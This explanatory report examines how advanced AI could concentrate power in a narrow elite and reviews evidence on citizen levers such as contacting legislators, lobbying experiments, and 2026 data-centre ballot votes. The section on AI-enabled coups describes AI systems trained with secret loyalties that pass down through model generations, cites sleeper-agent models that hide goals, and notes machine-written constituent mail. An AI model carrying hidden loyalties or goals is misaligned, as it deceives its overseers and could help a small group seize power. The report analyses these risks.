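# Keeping powerful AI from serving a narrow elite: practical options beyond writing to representatives, and the evidence for them

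## What is the worry about AI and elite power, and what would count as a remedy?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), power concentration means that a small group gains the ability to make important decisions without effective checks. The group might be the heads of a company that trains the most capable AI models, a president and a few officials, or a combination of the two. Wealthy and well-connected people have always had more say than others, and most countries have rules, from election law to antitrust, that limit the advantage. AI raises a further worry because even the most powerful people have so far needed the cooperation of many others, and machines that do the work of those others could end that need.

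### Why the powerful need other people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to states and economies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. People keep these institutions roughly in line with their wishes partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without intending to, because governments and firms cannot function unless ordinary people work, pay taxes and serve in armies. They note that this unplanned influence is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

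A state relies largely on its people's earnings for revenue, and it needs people to staff its ministries, courts and army. If it impoverishes them, its revenue falls. If it orders soldiers to shoot at a crowd that may include their relatives, some may refuse. Firms similarly need staff, and customers with wages to spend. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues claim that states widened schooling and political rights partly because they needed capable workers and willing soldiers.

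If AI did most of this work more cheaply, tax revenue would come from the profits of AI companies, and governments would lose their selfish reason to keep the population healthy and educated. Machines in the security forces would not hold back because they had relatives in the crowd. Large undertakings would also stop needing large numbers of people. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Each of those people can ask awkward questions, leak, resign or refuse, whereas a leader with an AI workforce would have nobody to persuade. Elections might well continue, but the strikes and mass refusals that once stood behind them would put little pressure on the government.

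The nearest real case is the "rentier state", a government that lives on oil or similar income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments become more independent of their citizens, because people who pay no tax take less part in politics and the state can buy the loyalty of the army and the upper classes. The comparison supports the argument only in part, because an oil state still has to recruit police and soldiers, and nobody has observed a state that needs neither taxpayers nor recruits. The claim that rulers who no longer need people will stop serving them therefore rests on reasoning about incentives. Whether it is right depends largely on whether constitutions, courts and habits of obeying the law can hold once citizens have lost that leverage.

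### How a small group could take control

80,000 Hours describes three routes to extreme concentration of power, which can reinforce one another. One is a power grab, in which a group uses AI to seize an existing institution, for instance by controlling enough of a country's military robots to stage a coup. Another is economic and requires no seizure. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, ministers would put the companies' interests ahead of voters'. A firm or country that kept a monopoly on the best AI for long enough might also grow richer than the rest of the world combined.

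The third route is interference with what people know, and some of it would be unplanned. Companies may keep quiet about what their systems can do, AI advisers may subtly favour the firms that built them, and lobbyists may tailor campaigns to a single legislator. Events may also move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. 80,000 Hours calls this the least studied of the three routes, and reports that the experts it spoke to disagree about which matters most. Even a successful coup in one country would leave its leaders well short of controlling all important decisions, because no government makes them all today.

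*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. It starts from the premise that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power in which AI systems replace the human supporters that coups have always needed. Three things would make such a coup more likely.

An institution's AI might be loyal only to its leader, even if nobody plotted to make it so. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country under pressure from a rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. In another, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that will follow any legal instruction, because managers think further ethical limits would hurt productivity.

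That second company is also open to secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions, trained into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. A chief executive whose engineers are all obedient AI systems could tell them to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would build it into the one after, until the descendants of a few compromised systems were working in ministries and armies. Researchers have already made "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. These laboratory demonstrations show that the trait is possible, but not whether testers would catch it in a system meant for the army.

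The third factor is exclusive access, where a few people keep the strongest AI abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking for themselves. They might not need to overpower a whole army, since some past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stood aside.

Forethought said in April 2025 that these risks require AI much more capable than the systems of that time, and that the loyalty problems arise only once governments and armies use such AI. It proposes safeguards, such as audits for secret loyalties and several suppliers for military AI, but concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power.

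Anthropic, an AI company, has tried to build into its models the kind of refusal that once came from soldiers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the company's description of how its model Claude should behave, tells the model not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's site, quotes the passage, which compares Claude to a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution remains a statement of intent from the company that trains the model, so the refusal depends on that company, unlike a soldier's conscience, which did not depend on the general.

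### The everyday form

A milder kind of concentration already exists. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through direct software connections. Firms in that position, and the donors who profit with them, have the motive and the money to shape AI rules in their favour. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is pessimistic about what voters can do about it, noting that countries with free and fair elections have long had great inequalities of wealth and influence. That pessimism goes further than the evidence allows, because the persistence of inequality does not show that elections never reduce it.

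In *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, Schneier and Sanders observe that AI also strengthens whoever already leads an organisation. A newly elected leader usually finds the civil service slow to change direction, but could easily change the instructions of a model that does the same work. They give the example of Ohio, which has spent five years revising its administrative code with AI to delete millions of words of outdated or redundant text. A government with other aims could use the same technique to remove every rule that burdens business. They add that outsiders can use AI too. In 2024, challengers to sitting members of Congress in Georgia and Pennsylvania used it to produce blog posts and personalised calls on a scale that once required a well-funded campaign.

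In the everyday form of the problem, people still have votes, jobs and purchasing power but struggle to use them well, while in the extreme form these tools stop giving them influence. 80,000 Hours expects concentrated wealth to buy political influence that makes a later power grab easier, so a remedy for today's lopsided politics may also block one route to the extreme form.

### Reasons for doubt

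Power may stay spread out without any special effort, and 80,000 Hours itself lists ways this could happen. AI might never become good enough at persuasion or research to transform politics. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems in a rapid loop, might fizzle and let slower companies catch up. Voters, journalists and existing officials all stand to lose power and will fight to keep it, and a would-be strongman may hesitate to rely on machines that could turn on him. The worry also assumes full automation, which is uncertain. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, leading AI researchers put a 50% chance on AI being able to do all human tasks by 2047, but their answer was 2116 when a nearly identical question asked about automating all human occupations.

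Several recent papers question other parts of the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted technological progress. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, observes that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and that who will receive the gains from automation is a hard economic question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one must explain why the available means of correction would fail.

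A third explanation, after the loss of popular leverage and manipulated information, is speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Elections and court cases would still follow their usual schedules, so forty years' worth of new technology would arrive during a four-year term of office. All three explanations are plausible, but they all assume that AI becomes far more capable than it is today, which many doubters dispute.

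Another objection is that concentration might reduce other dangers. A sole developer would have no rival to race against and so less reason to skimp on safety, and fewer people would have access to tools for making biological weapons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that capabilities held by many people may be hard to monitor. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation and technical work can also manage these risks, that the struggle to become the sole power might itself be reckless, and that some precautions address both kinds of danger, since an audit that catches a secret loyalty might also catch an AI with dangerous aims of its own. This reply is convincing for audits but weaker for proposals to make the strongest models widely available, which do involve a trade-off, and its profile leaves the net effect open.

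Remedies can also backfire. Stronger government oversight of AI companies makes a corporate power grab harder and may make one by officials easier.

### How serious do experts think it is?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares the danger with other risks from AI. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, who each had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to the field. They rated only the risks, out of 24, on which they claimed expertise, and 80 claimed it for "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". For each risk they rated, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels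 of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

Power centralization scored 3.47 out of 5, just below three risks that each scored 3.49. The panel estimated an 18.0% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 11%. The same precautions lowered the estimate for reckless competition between developers from about 17% to 7%, so the panel seems to think concentrated power is harder to mitigate. When all the experts named their three greatest worries, 23.5% included power centralization, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

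The ranking deserves more trust than the probabilities. The category mixes seizures of power with plain inequality, and a $100 billion loss counts as the same level of severity as the end of democracy. The 18% chance of catastrophe therefore covers much more than tyranny. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had put themselves forward, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which precautions would work.

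The panel judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, but gave the main responsibility for acting to AI developers, governments and regulators, who control the systems and write the rules.

### Levers, measures and four tests

That gap makes it useful to separate levers from measures. A lever is a way for people outside the centre of power to bring about change, such as a vote, a strike or a lawsuit. A measure is a rule or institution that limits what a small group can do with AI, such as a duty to undergo audits or a ban on a merger. An American "ballot measure" is a lever in this sense, because voters use it to pass a law, and the law is the measure. A successful campaign can produce a rule with no force, and an excellent rule can go unadopted for years because its supporters have no way to get it passed.

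The best evidence on which options work comes from field experiments and natural experiments. In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign a treatment in the real world, such as which legislators hear from their constituents, so they can attribute differences in outcomes to the treatment. A natural experiment relies on a chance event instead, such as rain on the day of a protest.

Four tests help to compare remedies of either kind.

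1. Who can start it? Any citizen or employee can begin some remedies. Others need a legislature, a regulator or the very executives whom the remedy would restrain.
2. Does it bind? A binding remedy has consequences for anyone who ignores it, through a court, a regulator or the design of the technology. A company's published promise usually has none.
3. Does it survive opposition from the powerful? They can lobby, sue, outspend and repeal. Forethought expects safeguards that no single person can switch off, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service, to outlast those that depend on a leader's goodwill.
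4. Does it still work once AI has replaced much human labour? A strike loses force as employers need fewer workers, while a rule that divides control of AI among several institutions does not rest on anybody's labour. No experiment can settle this one, because every study of a lever so far comes from a world in which the powerful still needed people. A lever that will weaken later can still be worth a great deal now, if people use it to put lasting measures in place first.

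## How much does writing to a representative achieve?

Any citizen can write to or phone a legislator, so this option passes the first of the four tests more easily than almost any other. It fails the second because a legislator can ignore every message. Many people contact politicians anyway. Lucy Page, an economist, cites a 2018 survey in which 23% of Americans had done so in the past year and 40% in the past five years. Strikes, lawsuits and ballot measures take far more time or money, so the results of contacting a legislator are a sensible baseline for judging them.

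### Experiments with legislators

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran an early test with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. According to *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a digest of such research by the advocacy group 50CAN, he randomly assigned 120 state legislators either to receive e-mails from the coalition's supporters or to a control group, then tracked two pivotal votes. Bergan (2023), in *Seeking Policy Impact?*, estimates that the e-mails raised support by 20 percentage points. *Writing Your Representatives*, an online review that favours such campaigns, gives an average of only three e-mails per legislator. Each member represented only about 3,000 people, so legislators may well have usually received no messages about a bill.

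*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) reports an experiment in Michigan on a bill that would require every public school to have an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned voters, read them a short description of the bill and asked whether they would urge their legislator to support it. Those who agreed were connected directly to the legislator's office. The researchers randomly divided the state's 148 legislators into a control group and three groups with targets of 22, 33 or 65 calls, spread over two weeks. Legislators in the three call groups were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those in the control group.

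Making 65 calls instead of 22 had no detectable extra effect. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that state legislators hear so little about most bills that a handful of calls is enough. With only 148 legislators, though, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest difference. The larger figure from New Hampshire doesn't show that e-mail works better than calling, because the two campaigns differed in state, bill and year.

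Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested the effect of giving legislators information without pressuring them. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a 2008 special session, then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished. Some legislators are therefore unresponsive because they don't know what their constituents want, and a reliable local poll can help.

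A later analysis by Coppock suggested that the effects in New Mexico had spread from informed legislators to like-minded colleagues, which would have nearly doubled the total effect. He withdrew that conclusion in *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2016) after he found a coding error. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that informing half a chamber will move the other half.

All three experiments involved state legislators and issues that drew fairly little attention. Bergan warns that the public and the press paid little attention to anti-bullying, and that the parties had not taken clear positions on it. He expects smaller effects on publicised, polarised issues. The Michigan campaign also had little competition, although some Republicans and at least one conservative Christian group opposed the bill. A regulation that threatens the profits of a company training the most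 capable AI models would meet much better-funded opposition.

Changing some votes also doesn't always change the outcome. The New Mexico House passed the tax rebate 51 to 16, according to Vote Smart, which compiles voting records. Opponents would have had to win over 18 of the 51 to defeat it. A shift of 12 points in a chamber that size is about eight votes, which is enough to change the result of a close vote but not a lopsided one.

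### Who gets a hearing

Constituents' influence looks larger when compared with that of paid advocates, at least in experiments. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators expert information about pending bills, but this did not raise the legislators' public support for the bills in any of the experiments. In one experiment, on bills to help veterans, a legislative staffer gave the same kind of briefing and raised support by about 4 points. Legislators seem to have discounted the lobbyists' information because it came from lobbyists. An earlier experiment cited in the paper found no effect from an interest group's own phone call, but some evidence that calls from constituents persuade legislators.

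The four experiments do not show that lobbying is harmless. Each lobbyist made only one or two approaches per session, and none of the experiments involved campaign money. Three of the four counted supportive tweets, which hardly any legislator posted. Professional lobbyists also spend years building relationships that a brief experiment cannot reproduce.

Donating seems to improve access to members of Congress and their senior staff. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) describes an experiment in which a political organisation sought meetings with 191 congressional offices on behalf of members who were campaign donors. The organisation told a random selection of the offices that the visitors had donated, and senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as in the rest. According to a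 news report quoted by Election Law Blog, 2.4% of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff when they thought the visitors were ordinary constituents, compared with 12.5% when they knew the visitors had donated. The donors were unremarkable, and Kalla and Broockman point out that none mentioned huge gifts to super PACs, the political committees that can spend without limit.

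Two other results complicate this. In a laboratory exercise from 2000, described by 50CAN, 69 congressional schedulers and senior staffers filled a mock diary and favoured constituents but not people linked to a political action committee. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors had greater access (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). However, officials are legally required to answer such requests, unlike requests for meetings. The field experiment with real congressional diaries deserves the most weight on Congress, though it measured access, not votes.

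It is much harder to establish whether unequal access produces unequal policy. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is the best-known attempt. It used 1,779 survey questions about proposed US policy changes from 1981 to 2002 to compare the views of people at the middle of the income scale with those of people at the 90th percentile, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people favoured, and about 45% of those that four in five favoured. Once the analysis accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the views of average citizens made almost no difference.

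Critics accept the data but dispute that reading of it. Average and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, which makes it hard for a statistical model to separate their influence. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) used simulations to show that the model tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens. *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns, 2015) argues that because the groups' preferences are so similar, policy would end up much the same whichever group the government followed. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found only 185 cases where the two groups' majorities differed. The affluent got their way in 53% of them and middle-income Americans in 47%.

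The critics make the stronger case about how often ordinary Americans lose. Gilens and Page still have a point about why ordinary Americans win, since a group that gets its way only because richer people agree has no protection when they stop agreeing. If AI made its owners far richer while others lost their wages, the two groups might well disagree more often. Other research does not settle the matter. In a 2021 systematic review cited in *Writing Your Representatives*, Elkjær and Klitgaard found that estimates of the public's influence varied greatly with the method.

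### Form letters and machine-written mail

A member of Congress receives far more mail than a state legislator, so three e-mails could not stand out. *Writing Your Representatives* reports 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013 and perhaps 3,000 now, although the recent figure has no primary source.

A thousand letters to a representative once meant that a thousand people had each spent time and a stamp. Software has removed nearly all of that time and expense. As *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* explains, an organiser can now produce ten thousand e-mails for about the price of a hundred. Duplicates and form letters have flooded inboxes, and legislators' staff have had to find new ways of interpreting them. The Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’* says that staff tend to disregard mass messages, but concedes that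 this is an oversimplification.

Staff accounts are consistent with this. In a 2011 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, senior staffers overwhelmingly said that constituents influence undecided members, and they rated visits and individual messages above form letters. Staffers have an obvious reason to say they listen to voters, so their ranking of contact methods is more informative than the amount of influence they report. Interviews with activists, lobbyists and legislative staff in *'Turning Out the Grassroots'*, a study of state environmental policy, also found that e-mail campaigns work only rarely and modestly, while contact by phone or in person still matters. The New Hampshire e-mails may well have been form letters, so form letters may work where mail is scarce.

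Language models remove the cue that staff have relied on, since they can give each of ten thousand messages its own wording, local detail and plausible life story. Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation*, tested whether legislators would notice. In 2020 they sent more than 30,000 e-mails to some 7,000 state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model. Legislators answered GPT-3's e-mails only about two percentage points less often than the students'. The experiment measured replies, not votes, and legislators in 2020 had little reason to suspect a machine. Models have improved enormously since then, and legislators have presumably become more suspicious.

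If staff keep treating individual wording as proof of effort, whoever runs the largest automated campaign can fake public opinion. If they start to doubt all written messages, a letter that took a citizen an evening to write counts for no more than a form letter. Both responses hurt real constituents. Checking that senders live in the district would stop made-up constituents, but it wouldn't stop a company from drafting polished letters for thousands of real people who barely care. A visit, a question at a public meeting or a conversation with a staffer who knows the caller is much harder to fake.

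### Contact about AI

The clearest organised attempt to influence legislators on AI is by ControlAI, a British group campaigning for binding limits on the most powerful systems. By its own account, it had briefed more than 70 UK lawmakers by May 2025. The Guardian reported that December that more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding regulation. The signatures are public and can be checked, but there is only ControlAI's word that the briefings led to them. It had no comparison group, and some signatories may have needed little persuading. Signing a statement also carries much less political risk than voting against the government. Even so, getting so many signatures from several parties on a technical subject is a real achievement, and the approach suits an early stage when few politicians have fixed views.

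It is similarly hard to tell how much writing to representatives contributed to American outcomes such as the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws, which Republican governors and a bipartisan group of state attorneys general had also opposed.

A frightening message can also win people's agreement while making them less likely to act, which is a problem for campaigners who want the public to write in. 50CAN describes an experiment with 101,451 people on an environmental group's mailing list. Adding a paragraph on how climate change would threaten readers' health or food made them more favourable to the cause, but cut the number who signed a petition by 13% and 15% respectively. In a later test with 100,708 people, describing the gains from clean energy raised signatures, while describing the harms of inaction lowered them. A campaign about losing power to a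 narrow elite is also a message about loss, though nobody has shown that warnings about AI work the same way.

### When it is worth the effort

Contacting a representative is most likely to work on a state or local bill that few people have heard of, before the parties have taken sides and while the vote is still close. Many AI questions fit that description, such as whether a city should buy a system to screen benefit claims. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that 19,000 messages have a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress, and that passing a bill costs about $58 million federally and $3.1 million in California, counting the value of volunteers' time. These estimates extrapolate from two experiments, each on a single bill, and include a guessed adjustment for the extra attention Congress receives, so the gap between the two costs is more believable than either figure.

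The content of a message also matters, particularly when the official disagrees with the writer. Bergan and two colleagues asked elected local officials to rate an imaginary constituent who had written an e-mail about the minimum wage. Officials rated writers who disagreed with them as less informed, less sincere and less representative of the community. Writers who summarised and cited a study seemed better informed, and the citation did not lower their other ratings. Because the e-mail was hypothetical, the experiment does not show that citations change votes.

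The evidence for sustained local organising is stronger than the evidence for writing letters. 50CAN describes a randomised trial in 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, where residents pressed police, shops and event sponsors to stop alcohol reaching teenagers. The communities with organisers changed their practices, and their shops became significantly less likely to serve young people. To achieve this, the organisers held 1,518 one-to-one meetings over two and a half years and recruited 2,415 residents.

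## What can voters decide directly, and can money outweigh them?

Voters can pass a charter amendment that their city has to obey, whereas a legislator can ignore their letters. In many parts of the United States, citizens can draft a law, collect signatures and put it to a vote (an initiative). They can also petition for a referendum on whether to keep something their council has approved, or for a recall, which can remove an official mid-term. MultiState (2026), a firm that follows state politics for companies, counts 23 states that allow citizen-initiated measures. Some others, such as Wisconsin, allow them only locally.

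In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, towns and cities in ten states voted on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They chose to restrict them in 40 of 41 votes. In the same elections, California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-off tax on billionaires' wealth, after its opponents had outspent its supporters by about ten to one.

### The data-centre votes

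About half of the 41 measures were in Ohio. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists the other states as California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin. Tallies differ, presumably because trackers disagree about what to include. The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour* reports at least 45 measures, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* gives 47. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes non-binding advisory questions and counts a "no" to a proposal to allow data centres as a vote for restriction. In every tally, the industry clearly won in only one place, the town of Harwood in North Dakota.

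The most common rule was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts, according to an article for developers in the National Law Review (2026). A conventional data centre fits under that cap, but the giant campuses that AI companies want do not. Critics call the threshold arbitrary and say it relies on outdated figures for average facility size. Other places adopted temporary pauses, for example of 180 days, or required voters to approve large projects. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it.

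WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared* (2026) gives unofficial results for Ohio, which show how much the measures varied.

| Place in Ohio | What the measure does | Vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Trenton | Bans data centres above 25 megawatts | 80% |
| Hubbard | Bans all data centres | 76% |
| Perry | Makes developers who want tax breaks post a bond to back their promises on jobs and tax revenue | 87% |
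| Wilmington | Reverses four rezonings next to a proposed data-centre campus | at least 79% |
| Grove City | Requires a citywide vote on any development above a set size, power demand or water use | 54.6% |
| Sprigg | Sets up a zoning review for "higher-impact development" | 53% |

Voters generally supported limits more than extra procedure. The two narrowest results in the table were for a review process and a requirement to hold more votes, although both measures also covered developments other than data centres.

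The margins were large in both Republican and Democratic places. Political scientist Barbara Trish puts the average at 49 percentage points in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (2026), and notes that deeply Republican Edgewater, Florida, and solidly Democratic Alhambra, California, both voted for bans. Voters mostly told reporters they were concerned about electricity bills, water and noise. Few of the reports mention concern about who controls AI, so the results are poor evidence that the public would vote for other limits on AI companies.

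Secrecy did anger people, however. In Piqua, Ohio, city commissioners approved a $1 billion data centre for Meta by emergency vote, skipping the usual three readings (WYSO, *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers*, 2026). A year later, voters capped the size of future data centres and recalled three commissioners, each by at least 70% of the vote. Voters also recalled the mayor of Urbana, another Ohio city.

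### How residents got onto the ballot

More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B, a news site that covers Black communities. In a small town, an initiative takes few signatures but a lot of persistence. Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* quotes an organiser's account from Upper Sandusky, Ohio. Officials first told residents they needed 155 valid signatures. The residents handed in 301, but officials accepted only 192, and the residents then learned that the city charter required 212. With hours left before the deadline, they collected another 50, bringing the total to 229.

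They also had legal help from Conserve Ohio, a coalition of lawyers and volunteers that drafted the text. Nine Ohio communities passed measures modelled on its proposal for a statewide cap. A shared template saves each town the cost of a lawyer and reduces the risk of a drafting error that invalidates the measure.

Elsewhere, petitions failed before anybody could vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes several cases from the spring. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petition forms lacked legal descriptions of the land. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that voters could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre. Campaigners in Joplin, Missouri, collected 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. The 40 wins therefore leave out places where opponents failed to get a vote, and where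 they may have been weaker.

State legislatures have also tried to make the initiative process harder. In November voters defeated four such measures, three of which would have required 60% majorities for certain proposals, as Edwards reports in *Voters approve two measures to expand the initiative and referendum process*. Voters in Missouri and Montana gave the process stronger constitutional protection. Legislatures had placed all the restrictive proposals on the ballot, while citizens had placed both protective ones. But between 2000 and August 2026 voters approved 17 of 39 proposals to restrict the process.

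### Two towns that said yes

Harwood has about 800 residents. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign there, needed 40 signatures and gathered 91 in three days, but about three-quarters of voters rejected his proposal. The mayor and the local chamber of commerce had campaigned against it. Construction was already under way, and a councilman warned that the developer might take its site out of the town, along with the tax revenue. Swartz also blamed the wording that officials chose for the ballot, saying that "even I would've voted no".

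On 1 December, Clarksville, Arkansas, became another exception. Opponents had collected signatures to force a vote on two ordinances, which let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion data centre and cut the centre's property tax by 65% for 30 years. The developer, Serverfarm, has to repay the bonds. About 65% of some 1,006 voters backed the ordinances, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). Serverfarm had given $150,000 to the local school district and opened an office in town. Debra Hobbs, one of the people who forced the vote, thinks this spending helped win voters over.

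Both projects were already under construction and had local leaders' support, so a vote against them threatened revenue the town expected. Promises of money alone don't explain the results, because Trenton's government had offered residents a year without the general-fund property tax, cheaper YMCA membership and millions of dollars for schools, and 80% of voters still chose the ban. The New Republic lists another vote in North Dakota on 15 December.

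### What a local ban achieves

Some of the votes stopped planned projects. Trenton's ban ended a plan to annex land for a 1,000-megawatt Amazon data centre and cast doubt on a 250-megawatt one that the property company Prologis was already building, according to WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026). Sunbury's ban blocked a $2 billion Amazon project due to start in 2028.

Projects that already have permits will mostly go ahead, because state law often protects existing approvals. Piqua's officials said they did not know whether the new cap would affect Meta's site. In Urbana, the developer Thor Equities sued in June, months before the vote, over earlier zoning changes and a moratorium. It has offered the city $50 million to settle if the city lets it build, while the city could owe more than $100 million if it loses the suit. A local measure can therefore pass the second of the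 four tests, because it is binding, but struggle with the third, because a developer can afford a lawsuit more easily than a small city can.

The larger limitation is that these measures govern land, not what an AI model may do, who controls it or who profits from it. A company that loses one site can look for another, and Ohio alone has more than 200 data-centre projects planned or under construction. The bans might also strengthen the companies that built early. According to the National Law Review article, which is aimed at developers, existing sites "face less new competition and may command stronger rents". If so, restrictions would concentrate power by helping firms that already own computing capacity and hurting newcomers. The article cites only early market commentary for this, and 40 local votes are probably too few to move national prices. Statewide bans in several large states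 would be a better test.

Local votes can still give residents bargaining power, because AI companies have to get land and electricity somewhere. Perry's measure uses this most directly, since it makes a developer's promises financially enforceable. The votes may also lead to broader rules. An industry group responded with a voluntary pledge on transparency and local investment, and Democrats who had called for tougher oversight won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio. Data centres were one of many issues in those races, so nobody can say how much they affected the results.

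Conserve Ohio now wants a constitutional amendment that would ban data centres above 25 megawatts across the state. In November it had about 150,000 signatures. Ohio requires valid signatures equal to 10% of the votes in the last governor's race, and high turnout in November probably raised the requirement from about 413,000 to more than 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). A group of neighbours can collect enough signatures to qualify a measure in a town of a few thousand people, but a state of nearly twelve million takes a much larger organisation.

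It is hard to say how much data-centre companies spent trying to prevent this. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claims that the companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 nationwide. Capital B reports the ratio without explaining how the group calculated it, and the group has an interest in showing that people can beat money. The evidence for a spending gap is firmer in particular places. In Trenton, a committee with funds from Prologis and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce advertised and canvassed against the ban, and lost heavily.

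### The billionaire tax

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of Californians worth more than $1 billion, excluding real estate and certain retirement assets. Its main sponsor, the health workers' union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, expected it to raise $100 billion over five years, with 90% going to healthcare. Voters rejected it 52.8% to 47.2%.

Supporters argued that California needed the money because federal cuts would leave about 2 million residents without health insurance. They also said that billionaires pay little income tax on their gains, since an increase in the value of shares is not taxed until the owner sells. In an open letter quoted by CBS News, economists including the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz said that Californian billionaires paid state income tax equal to 1.6% of their $1.4 trillion gain in wealth between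 2019 and 2025. The economists also noted that venture investment in California had grown since the proposal appeared, which they took as a sign that it was not driving business away. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said he did not mind paying.

Opponents mainly argued that the rich would leave and the state would lose their future income tax. A Stanford study estimated that billionaires' departures had already removed about $540 billion, or 30%, of the wealth the tax might have reached, and that the tax might raise only about $30 billion. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, warned that a one-off tax would not solve the state's budget problems and said he preferred a federal tax on billionaires. Others objected that the measure did not guarantee how much each hospital or clinic would receive. The objectors differ widely in their politics, and some, such as Newsom, have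 supported other tax increases on the rich.

The campaign for Proposition 40, California's proposed billionaire tax, raised $33.5 million, while ultra-wealthy opponents gave $378.4 million, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million to Building a Better California, a committee he had set up to fight the tax. These sums come from news organisations, and an Associated Press report carried by WFTV similarly puts the spending ratio at 10 to 1. The opponents' total includes money for two rival measures, so it somewhat overstates what they spent on Proposition 40.

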